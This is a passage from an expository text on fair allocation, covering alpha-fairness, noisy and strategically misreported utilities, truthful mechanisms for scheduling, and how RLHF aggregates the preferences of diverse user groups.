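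The limits can also be much too cautious. To guarantee a loss of no more than 20%, a designer with four agents would choose an α of about 0.5. On that day, even max-min would have met the target, and α = 0.5 would have left the worst-off airline with 17% less than it could have had. Past data are therefore worth using when the agents can agree on them and conditions are unlikely to change much.

A designer may be able to avoid choosing α in advance by finding a small set of allocations that includes a nearly optimal one for every α. The people responsible can then compare actual outcomes. In the machine example, the sum, Nash welfare and max-min allocations are enough. For every α, at least one of the three has a power mean of at least 82% of the best possible. The sum allocation is the best of the three when α is below about 0.38, Nash welfare is best from there to 2, and max-min is best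 above 2. To build such a set for another problem, a designer can solve the problem for a few values of α, check the values in between, and add another allocation wherever the percentage is too low.

Averaging is a cruder method. Bertsimas and colleagues note that, in a convex problem, the average of these three allocations achieves at least a third of the best possible value on each objective. In the machine example, the average gives utilities of about (2.9, 0.6, 0.3), which is considerably better than that guarantee. In other problems, though, the average may not be Pareto efficient.

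### The case for priority

Parfit used the name *priority view* for the idea that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This view counts every gain, as the sum objective does, and gives special concern to the worst-off, as max-min does. Mathematically, it corresponds to maximising Σ g(uᵢ), where g always rises but becomes less steep as uᵢ increases. Alpha-fairness has this form whenever α is positive and finite.

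The priority view avoids some of the worst results of both objectives. A trivial gain for the worst-off agent can't outweigh unlimited losses for others who are only slightly better off, and only a larger gain elsewhere can justify a severe loss. Unlike a concern with equality, the priority view considers how badly off each agent is regardless of what the others have, so an unaffected third agent can't reverse the choice between two outcomes as it can with rank weights. But enough small gains can still outweigh a severe loss, so someone who thinks the worker in Scanlon's example should be rescued no matter how many people are watching needs a floor or a stricter rule.

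A designer can easily count priority twice. If utility rises with the square root of income, an extra dollar already adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, and setting α = 0.5 gives the poor person further weight. The designer may intend this, but one who used the square root to represent fairness should maximise the plain sum.

A more serious objection comes from Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a single agent can have a utility of 4 for certain or an equal chance of 0 and 9, and these utilities already reflect the agent's attitude to risk. The gamble has an expected utility of 4.5, so the agent prefers it. A rule that adds up the square roots of utilities after the draw gives the certain outcome a score of 2 and the gamble an average score of 1.5, so it selects the option the agent likes less, even though nobody else is affected. Taking the square root of expected utility instead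 avoids this, but the rule then permits a lottery that leaves someone with nothing, which was the problem with ex ante max-min.

Critics also object that the parameter is arbitrary. Chen and Hooker find no clear meaning for α apart from its role in the formula, and they have the same complaint about the weights in a mixture of the sum and the minimum. Nash's bargaining axioms single out α = 1, but Chen and Hooker point out that the axioms exclude the comparisons between agents that a judgement of fairness seems to need. The result also depends on what each agent would get if bargaining failed, so an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement.

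One reply is that using the sum or max-min means choosing a value of α, 0 for the sum and infinity for max-min, and a designer has to defend that choice too. The questions about acceptable losses also give α a concrete meaning, even if people's answers vary. Floors and gaps have their own units, so a designer can base them on something outside the formula, such as the amount of water a household needs.

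The choice of α may also matter less than the objection implies. On the first day of flight delays, the totals for all values of α from 1 upwards were within about 2% of each other, and the worst-off airline's saving varied by less than 8%. But in the machine example, increasing α over the same range lowers the total from 3.3 to 2 and doubles the minimum. A designer should therefore solve the problem for several values before deciding how much effort to put into justifying one.

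## Checking for noisy estimates and false reports

In the examples so far, the agents' utilities were exact and honestly reported. In practice, a designer estimates them from surveys, tests or the agents' own reports, and errors or lies can change who gets what.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose 100 agents all have a utility of 10, and the designer estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors largely cancel out in the average, which is typically wrong by only about 0.1. The estimated minimum is much too low, because it belongs to whichever agent had the most negative error. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the highest and lowest of 100 such draws are about 5 standard deviations apart on average. The lowest is therefore about 2.5 below the mean, so the designer sees a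 minimum of about 7.5 when the true one is 10. With 10 agents, the designer would underestimate the minimum by about 1.5.

Max-min then directs help to the agent with the estimate of 7.5, who is no worse off than anyone else. If the designer measures that agent again, the new estimate will be 10 on average even if the help did nothing, so the agent will seem to have gained 2.5.

The bias also affects comparisons between policies. Suppose two policies would each give all 100 agents a utility of 10, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. The lowest estimates will be about 7.5 and 8.75, so max-min will usually favour the second policy just because the designer has better data about it.

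The sum objective has a similar problem when returns are constant, because it gives everything to the agent with the highest estimated rate, which is probably an overestimate. But if the agents are really equal, this mistake doesn't reduce the total. In the machine example, suppose the designer estimates agent 3's rate as 0.5 instead of 1. The sum solution doesn't change, but max-min increases agent 3's time from 40 minutes to 48. The true utilities become (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), so agent 3 is now the best-off agent and the true minimum has fallen from 0.67 to 0.4.

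### Reducing the effect of noise

When the agents are groups, the simplest remedy is to take larger samples from small groups. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population and group B makes up 10%, and utilities within each group have a standard deviation of 10. If the designer interviews 900 people from A and 100 from B, the standard errors of the group averages are 0.33 and 1. Interviewing 500 from each makes both errors 0.45, but raises the error of the population average from 0.32 to 0.40. Equal samples are therefore better than proportional ones for max-min, but worse for the sum.

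Measurement can also use up money that would otherwise help people. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, model an aid programme that aims to maximise total welfare and pays for measurement and aid from one budget. If interviewing one person costs a tenth as much as helping one, 2,000 interviews use up money that could have helped 200 people. In their worst-case analysis of large populations, targeting the worst-off groups is better than looking for the worst-off individuals if the groups differ and measuring a person costs at least as much as helping one.

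Another remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the overall average, and the least reliable estimates furthest. If the true utilities have variance τ² and an estimate's error has variance s², the designer keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the estimate's distance from the average. Suppose the average is 10 and τ = 1. A small group with an estimate of 6 and s = 2 keeps a fifth of its distance, which moves it to 9.2. A large group with an estimate of 8 and s = 0.5 keeps four-fifths, which moves it to 8.4, so the large group now appears worse off.

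Shrinkage can hide a small group that really is in trouble, so a large correction is a good reason to collect more data about that group. Shrinkage also pulls the estimates too close together, so the lowest one tends to be higher than the true minimum. With 100 agents and τ = s = 1, the lowest true utility is about 7.5 on average, compared with about 6.5 for the lowest raw estimate and 8.2 for the lowest estimate after shrinkage.

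A confidence bound can help show whether an apparent worst case is real. A single estimate has a 5% chance of being more than 1.64 standard deviations too low, so about five of the estimates for 100 equal agents will be that low. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the designer needs a threshold of about 3.3 standard deviations, which the estimate of 7.5 doesn't reach. If overlooking someone in serious need would be worse than a false alarm, the designer can instead rank agents by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. This gives priority to the agents with the least data.

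The designer can also maximise the average of the lowest tenth of utilities. With 100 equal agents, the estimate of this average is about 1.7 standard deviations too low, compared with 2.5 for the minimum, and it varies about half as much from one survey to the next. But the worst-off agent can lose out if others in the lowest tenth gain more.

### Privacy and the minimum

The minimum's sensitivity to individual agents also makes it hard to protect their privacy. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard that requires changes to one person's data to have little effect on the probabilities of a program's outputs. Programs usually meet it by adding random noise, and they need more noise if one person's data can change the result a lot.

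Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one person's score falls to 0, the minimum falls by 0.5, while the average falls by only 0.0005. Noise large enough to hide that change in the minimum would make the minimum almost useless. Jacobsen and Kohli give this sensitivity as their reason for studying the sum first. They leave private methods for max-min and Nash welfare to future work, but don't prove that such methods are impossible. Averaging the lowest tenth would help here too, because one person could then change the result by at most 0.01.

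The allocation itself can also reveal private information. Jacobsen and Kohli point out that receiving an anti-poverty benefit shows that the recipient is poor. They therefore use a weaker standard, in which each person learns only their own result and other people's results reveal little about that person.

### How agents gain by lying

Agents who know the objective may misreport their utilities to get a larger share. The table shows the results in the machine example if the designer believes the rates the agents report. The true rates are 6, 3 and 1.

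| Rule and reports | Minutes for agents 1, 2, 3 | True utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min, all honest | 6⅔, 13⅓, 40 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Max-min, agent 1 claims 3 | 12, 12, 36 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Max-min, agent 1 claims 0.5 | 36, 6, 18 | 3.6, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Sum, all honest | 60, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Sum, agent 3 claims 7 | 0, 0, 60 | 0, 0, 1 |

Agents gain by understating their productivity under max-min and by overstating it under the sum. Under the sum, agent 3's lie cuts the total from 6 to 1. Agent 1 could respond by claiming 8, and the claims could keep rising until the reports contained no useful information.

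To estimate how much an agent could gain by lying, a designer can change that agent's report slightly and solve the problem again. Under max-min, if agent 1 understates its rate by 10%, its true utility rises by about 10%. Agent 3 gains only about 3% from the same understatement because it already has most of the hour. Nash welfare gives the agents equal time whatever rates they report, so misreporting a rate doesn't help in this example.

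### Payments that make honesty the best choice

If agents can pay or receive money, the designer can remove the incentive to lie under the sum objective. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments*, named after three economists, work as follows:

1. Choose the outcome with the highest total reported utility.
2. For each agent, work out the highest total the others could have had without that agent.
3. Charge the agent the difference between that total and what the others actually get.

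Suppose the rates in the machine example are in dollars per hour. Agent 1 gets the hour and pays $3, which is what agent 2 would have gained from the hour if agent 1 had been absent. Agent 1 has a net gain of $3, and agents 2 and 3 get nothing and pay nothing. If agent 3 claimed a rate of 7, it would win an hour worth $1 to it and pay $6, for a loss of $5. If agent 1 claimed 4, it would still win and pay $3, and if it claimed 2, it would lose the hour and its $3 gain.

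Nisan and Ronen (2001) give the general argument in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*. An agent's net gain is its own true utility plus the others' reported utility, minus an amount that its report can't affect. The agent therefore wants the outcome that maximises the sum of these two utilities, which is the outcome the designer chooses if the agent is honest.

The argument assumes that agents value money in the same way as their other gains and that each acts alone. If agent 2 secretly agreed to report a rate of 0, agent 1's payment would fall from $3 to $1, and they could share the saving. The designer must also find the true maximum. Nisan and Ronen note that replacing it with an approximation usually makes lying worthwhile again. The reports measure willingness to pay, so a poor agent with an urgent need may lose to a rich agent with a mild preference.

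### What honesty costs in min-max scheduling

VCG payments don't solve min-max problems, because they give each agent a reason to improve the total rather than the worst outcome. For example, suppose n machines have different owners, and only the owner knows how long each job would take on their machine. Each owner wants to maximise their payment minus the time their machine spends working, while the designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible.

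VCG gives each job to the machine that reports the shortest time and pays it the second-shortest reported time. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, shows how badly this can work. Suppose ten machines must do ten jobs, and each job takes 1 minute on machine 1 and 1.1 minutes on any other. VCG gives all ten jobs to machine 1, which finishes after 10 minutes, although giving each machine one job would finish them all in 1.1 minutes.

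With n machines, the busiest machine's time under VCG is at most n times the optimum. That time is at most the total time across all machines. Because VCG minimises the total, its total is no greater than that of the best min-max schedule, which is at most n times the longest time in that schedule.

A *mechanism* is a rule that sets allocations and payments. It is *truthful* if each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved this in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). Earlier researchers had proved only lower bounds of up to 3, and then one that grew with √n.

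The proof uses a constraint that every truthful mechanism must satisfy. If a machine lowers its reported times for the jobs it received and raises them for all other jobs, it must receive the same jobs. Christodoulou and colleagues adjust the reports in this way to find an input on which one machine gets n jobs and takes about n minutes. If the other machines had taken all but one of those jobs, everything would have finished in about 1 minute.

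The result holds even with unlimited computing time, so the loss comes entirely from the need for honest reports. But it is a worst-case result, and it assumes that each owner has a separate private time for every job. If the job sizes are public and each owner's only private information is their machine's speed, a truthful mechanism can find the exact optimum.

### Why max-min is harder still

Earlier work had shown that no truthful mechanism always finds the exact max-min allocation of indivisible items. Mu'alem and Schapira (2015), in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, proved that a deterministic truthful mechanism can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best minimum either, even with two agents, two items and additive utilities.

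A version of their argument with simple numbers shows why a mechanism can't guarantee even half of the best minimum. Agent 1 values item A at 2 and item B at 0.5. Agent 2 could have either of two sets of values:

- If agent 2 values A at 4 and B at 1.1, giving it B produces a minimum of 1.1, while giving it A produces only 0.5. The mechanism must give it B.
- If agent 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, giving it B produces a minimum of 0.2, while giving it A produces 0.5. The mechanism must give it A.

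Agent 2's report can affect what it pays only by changing which item it gets. Let p be the price of A minus the price of B. In the first case, agent 2 will pretend to have the second set of values unless p is at least 2.9, which is how much more it values A than B. In the second case, it will pretend to have the first set unless p is at most 0.3. No price satisfies both conditions. The same argument works for any other fraction if the values are further apart.

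The result assumes that the mechanism allocates every item and that the minimum doesn't include payments. Narrower problems can still have truthful solutions. The leximin lottery for classrooms needed no payments because a school could not gain anything useful by lying. Applicants to a citizens' assembly, however, could gain by lying.

### Randomisation and verification

Randomisation roughly halves the worst-case loss in min-max scheduling. A randomised mechanism is *universally truthful* if honesty is best even for an agent who knows the result of the random draw, and *truthful in expectation* if honesty is best only on average. For two machines, Nisan and Ronen gave a universally truthful mechanism with a factor of 7/4, compared with 2 for the best deterministic one.

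Mu'alem and Schapira had proved the best general lower limit for n machines, 2 − 1/n, so a mechanism with a small constant factor still seemed possible. In November 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues ruled this out in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*. They proved that the factor is at least (n + 1)/2, even for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, and gave a universally truthful mechanism with a factor close to n/2 when n is large. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) proved the same lower limit by a different method in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Li also proved it and gave a mechanism that matches it exactly for seven or more machines. With ten machines, the best guarantee therefore falls from 10 times the optimum to 5.5 times.

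Li explains the limit with an example in which a central machine has one job that only it can do quickly, in 1 minute. It also shares one job with each of the other n − 1 machines, and either machine can do the shared job in 1 minute. The best schedule gives every shared job to the other machine and finishes in 1 minute. But if we look at a shared job by itself, its two machines are identical, so a rule that treats machines alike gives each a probability of 1/2. Li proves that a truthful mechanism must effectively use these separate probabilities even when all the jobs are present. The central machine's expected working time is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 minutes.

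Verification helps much more. Nisan and Ronen show that a truthful mechanism can achieve the exact min-max optimum if the designer can observe how long each job actually takes before paying. The mechanism pays each owner for the time their machine worked, plus a bonus that falls as the longest working time rises. The designer calculates each owner's bonus from the actual times of that owner's machine and the reported times of the other machines.

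In their example, three jobs take 10, 30 and 45 minutes on machine 1 and 100, 60 and 100 minutes on machine 2. The best schedule takes 60 minutes, with jobs 1 and 3 on machine 1 and job 2 on machine 2. The table shows how lying or working slowly would change the bonus of machine 1's owner.

| What machine 1's owner does | Longest time used for the bonus |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and works at full speed | 60 |
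| Claims 200 minutes for job 3, to avoid it | 100 |
| Claims 4 minutes for job 2, to get it | 85 |
| Reports honestly but takes 100 minutes instead of 55 | 100 |

The bonus can pay for each minute that a machine saves compared with doing without it. Machine 2 alone would take 260 minutes, so machine 1's bonus is 200, and machine 1 alone would take 85, so machine 2's bonus is 25. The designer then pays 340 in total for 115 minutes of work. Nisan and Ronen show that much smaller bonuses also work, as long as they still rise when the longest time falls. With smaller bonuses, though, an owner who would lose little by misreporting may not bother to report carefully.

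This mechanism needs an exact solution to an NP-hard problem, and simply substituting an approximate one makes it untruthful. When the number of machines is fixed and job times fall within known limits, Nisan and Ronen avoid this by rounding the times before calculating the schedule and the bonuses. Their rounded version runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

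## Training a language model for people who disagree

A company that trains one language model for millions of people makes a decision that affects them all. Users disagree about politics, the length and tone of answers, and what the model should refuse to do. The agents here are the users, or groups of them, and an agent's utility is how well the model's answers suit it.

### How standard training averages preferences

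Most people can't put a meaningful number on the quality of a paragraph, but they can say which of two paragraphs they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train language models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the predominant method of aligning them. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then show people pairs of its answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will choose. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

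Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A single reward model treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person. Suppose 80% of them come from group A, whose members choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time. The other 20% come from group B, whose members choose the longer one 20% of the time. In the pooled data, people choose the longer answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time, so the reward model scores it about 1.15 higher. The language model then learns to write longer answers for everyone.

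Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, point out this implicit averaging and measure how badly it fits each group. The pooled figure of 76% is 14 percentage points from group A's preference and 56 from group B's. If two groups' preferences are a distance d apart, the average is (1 − η)d from those of the group that supplies a share η of the data. A group's weight therefore depends on how many comparisons it supplies rather than on how many users belong to it.

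Their theorem extends this to the rewards and then to the language model. If rewards are linear in an answer's features, the parameters of the single reward model differ from those that fit the group by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where D is an upper bound on the size of the features and ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. With two groups, ε equals d. The group also does worse under the resulting language model than under one trained for it alone, and the lower bound on this gap rises with ε(1 − η).

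Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the limitation applies to max-min training as well as to averaging. Any single model that serves two groups with conflicting preferences will serve at least one of them less well than that group's own model would. The theorem is a good reason to worry about small, distinctive groups, but it doesn't show which compromise to choose.

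### Maximising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group and then training one language model to maximise the lowest group's reward, minus the penalty for leaving the starting model. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
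3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its own annotators. Return to step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
5. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, and return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way to find groups that nobody has labelled. Steps 4 and 5 put all the weight on whichever group is currently worst off, so they can oscillate like the learner in the clinic example.

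In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and a minority preferred short ones. With a single reward, the model wrote reviews that were very positive but too long. With max-min, its reviews were positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone, so a short positive review suited both groups. The test therefore showed that averaging can miss a good compromise, but it didn't show how max-min handles a real conflict.

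The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The method sorted all users into the correct groups by its fourth round. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

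The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each trained model's answers over the original model's, judging first by group A's preferences and then by group B's. In the last row, group A is the majority.

| Training | First pair (A, B) | Second pair (A, B) | Third pair (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
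| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

In all three pairs, single-reward training on unequal groups made the model worse for the minority than no further training. The evidence for max-min is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the max-min model on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle row, where the gains for group B are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily explain the two smaller gains.

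### When the minority is small

A max-min method needs an accurate reward model for the worst-off group, which may also be the group with the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's rewards only from that group's comparisons, so the error shrinks with the square root of the group's own sample size. With 10,000 comparisons in total, a group with a 1% share has 100, and its error is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Noise in the lowest estimate, discussed in the previous section, adds to the problem.

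Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this error by assuming the groups have some preferences in common. Their method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and describes each group's reward as a weighted mixture of those traits. A small group then needs only enough data to estimate its weights. If both groups like correct answers, for example, the majority's comparisons help the reward model recognise correct answers for the minority too.

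They tested this on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how often each model's answers scored higher under the minority's scoring rule than those of a model trained on the true rewards.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared traits |
|---|---|---|
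| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain is 20 percentage points, at a minority share of 5%. At 15% and above, separate reward models did better, perhaps because the minority then had enough data to reveal differences that the shared traits blurred. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 1% than at 5%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. On the film reviews, shared traits did better at every share tested, but by at most 7.5 points. Shared traits are therefore worth trying when a minority is small, but collecting more comparisons from that minority is safer because it doesn't depend on what the groups have in common.

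### Whether standard training maximises the sum

Standard training averages people's choices, which show the strength of a preference only imperfectly, so it can fail to maximise the sum of their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two answers and two types of user. For 70% of users, the first answer is better by 1 unit. For the other 30%, it is worse by M units. If M = 3, the average utility of the first answer relative to the second is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the sum objective selects the second. But the majority chooses the first answer 73% of the time and the minority chooses it 5% of the time. Overall, people choose it 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 5% = 53% of the time, so standard training favours it. Raising M to 100 hardly changes the 53%, because the minority already rejects the first answer almost every time.

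Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, standard training weights each user by the average variance of that user's choices. Users with the strongest preferences therefore get the least weight. The variance is about 0.05 for a user who picks the same answer 95% of the time, and 0.25 for one who is equally likely to pick either answer.

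Their remedy trains the reward model to predict only which answer most people prefer, not by how much. This ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with AI personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the example with 70% and 30%, where utilities are far from symmetric and most choices favour the wrong answer.

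Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can be in the worst case. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. Someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5.

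If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 when β = 1, 2.5 when β = 5 and 5 when β = 10. The limit rises with β because highly reliable choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but little about their strength.

The proof uses a population in which the comparisons contain no information. With β = 5, suppose about 20% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value a at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong but moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%. Since the majority is four times as large, the two effects cancel, and each answer wins half of its comparisons. Answer a has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, so a method that can't tell them apart will usually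 lose about 60% of the possible welfare.

Gölz and colleagues prove that an existing method, *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), achieves the best possible distortion. NLHF looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model's answers would beat more than half the time. Standard RLHF can have much larger distortion, which can grow exponentially with β when the comparisons mostly concern answers that the starting model rarely gives.

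An example with β = 10 shows how this happens. Out of every 1,000 users, 999 value answers a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, and one values them at 0, 1 and 0. Almost every comparison in the data includes c, but the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty for moving away from that model keeps it rare. In practice, training chooses between a and b. The majority nearly always prefers c to both, so the one unusual user accounts for most of b's wins, and b wins slightly more often than a. Standard training therefore selects b, with an average utility of 0.001, over a, with an average utility of 0.1.

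*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to a mismatch between how common answers are in the comparisons and how common they are in the starting model's output. It studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards before training the language model. In a representative case, the distortion of this version is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. If an answer is a million times as common in the comparisons as in the starting model's output, B is about 14. Without a mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper therefore calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

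This is a fair description if developers collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers, as the standard procedure requires, but it is less reliable if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Even without that mismatch, a distortion proportional to β can mean a large loss when people's choices are very consistent. Standard training is best seen as a rough approximation to the sum objective, with annotators in place of users. It doesn't reliably protect a minority, and even someone who wants to maximise the sum has a reason to check the data.

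### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Low distortion for the whole population doesn't guarantee much for any particular group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead compare each group's average utility with the most it could get from any single permitted lottery over answers. As with the earlier rule that measures each agent's gain as a share of its maximum, a group that no answer suits well doesn't dominate the result.

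Their method gives different answers to different users, depending on the groups they belong to. If the groups don't overlap, a designer can simply train on each one separately. But a user may be young, a parent and a beginner, and these groups may prefer different answers. Treating every combination as a separate group would create up to 1,024 training problems for ten groups and leave very little data for most of them. The method instead works like this:

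1. Keep one lottery over answers and one weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of that user's groups according to the weights.
3. Ask the user to compare two answers.
4. Use the result to update the lottery and the weight of every group the user belongs to.
5. After training, give each new user an answer from the average of all the mixtures that the method would have used for someone in the same groups.

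With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. The number of users needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, the method needs about ten times as many users for the same accuracy.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person in the training sample. They chose six overlapping groups, including one of everyone and others based on age, expertise and working from home. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group in each test, averaged over many runs.

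| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise training | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

At a distortion of 1.28, the worst-served group got about 78% of its best possible utility, compared with about 93% at 1.08. Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than either method that learned one lottery for the whole population. Those methods raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. In the second test, random choice did badly, partly because two of the six answers were false and few personas liked them.

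Much of the improvement probably comes from giving people different coffees rather than from a fairer way of choosing one coffee for everybody. Both tests also involved a few fixed options, not a language model that can write anything. The researchers had already seen some of the coffee data and chose the groups partly by judgement, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen in advance.

They contrast their guarantee with an earlier method, *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, which minimises the largest training error of any group. Like the agent who cannot be helped, a group whose choices are inconsistent keeps a high error however well the model serves it. The method can then keep concentrating on that group while another falls far short of its own best result.

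### What the designer still has to choose

The algorithms need either a list of groups or the number of groups. MaxMin-RLHF can find groups from people's choices, so the designer doesn't have to assume that people of the same age or nationality agree. But if the designer asks for two groups and the population has three, the smallest will probably be merged with another, and averaging will obscure its preferences. Asking for more groups leaves less data for each. The people most at risk are those whose choices the reward models predict badly, so a designer should check how other groupings would affect them.

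Max-min also requires different groups' rewards to be comparable, which preference comparisons alone can't ensure. As in the machine example, the result depends on where each agent's zero lies. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the choices its reward model predicts, because only differences matter, but it makes the group appear better off, so max-min may do less for it. The result may therefore depend on arbitrary details of the reward models' training or normalisation.

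The designer can set the zero point of each group's reward scale by measuring gains over a common baseline. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a random choice between two possible answers as the baseline. The scale's unit remains a problem, because careless annotators appear to have weak preferences. If a group prefers one answer 90% of the time, the fitted rewards for the two answers differ by 2.2. If a fifth of its members' choices are replaced by random clicks, the difference falls to 1.5. Asking the same people some questions twice would help separate carelessness from indifference.

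Even if rewards can be compared across users, the designer has to decide how much influence a small group should have over a shared model. Suppose 98% of users each gain 1 unit from a frank answer and the other 2% each lose 10, while a cautious answer gives everyone 0. The average utility of the frank answer is 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, so the sum objective selects it. Max-min selects the cautious answer because its worst-off users get 0 rather than −10.

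Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the sum while limiting the harm to any person or group, with max-min as a special case. If the model can randomise and the limit is an average loss of 1 unit, it can give the frank answer 10% of the time. The right limit depends on why the minority objects. Frank medical advice that some readers find distasteful is different from an answer that exposes them to harassment, though a reward model could give both the same score.

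A limit on harm also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two rules under which people gain nothing by lying. Under one, people vote separately on each question, so only the direction of their preference counts. Under the other, the designer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. But voting doesn't account for how much people care, and a random choice can't take advantage of a compromise that everyone would accept.

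### When different answers remove the conflict

Many disagreements disappear if the model can give different people different answers. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. If everyone faces the same lottery over the two answers, average utility is 1/2 whatever the probabilities, but giving each user their preferred answer raises it to 1. Maximising either the sum or the minimum then requires no sacrifice from anyone. Personalised answers suit preferences about length, tone and level of detail, which mainly affect the reader. A setting that users can change may be enough, and it avoids guessing which group they belong to.

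How well personalisation works depends on what the system knows about its users. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when this information is unrelated to users' preferences, the worst-case limit is the same as for a single shared lottery. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion can approach 1. Collecting more personal details might make the groups more informative, but it would reduce users' privacy. A designer should also decide which features of an answer may vary. For example, a model shouldn't give users a false explanation of why the sky is blue just because they enjoy it and might rate it highly.

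Giving different users different answers doesn't resolve a conflict about what the model does to other people. If members of a minority object to the model helping others harass them, giving them polite answers doesn't stop the harassment. The same is true when one decision applies to everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to people's preferences about who should receive a kidney. A model could explain the decision differently to each patient, but only one can have the kidney.
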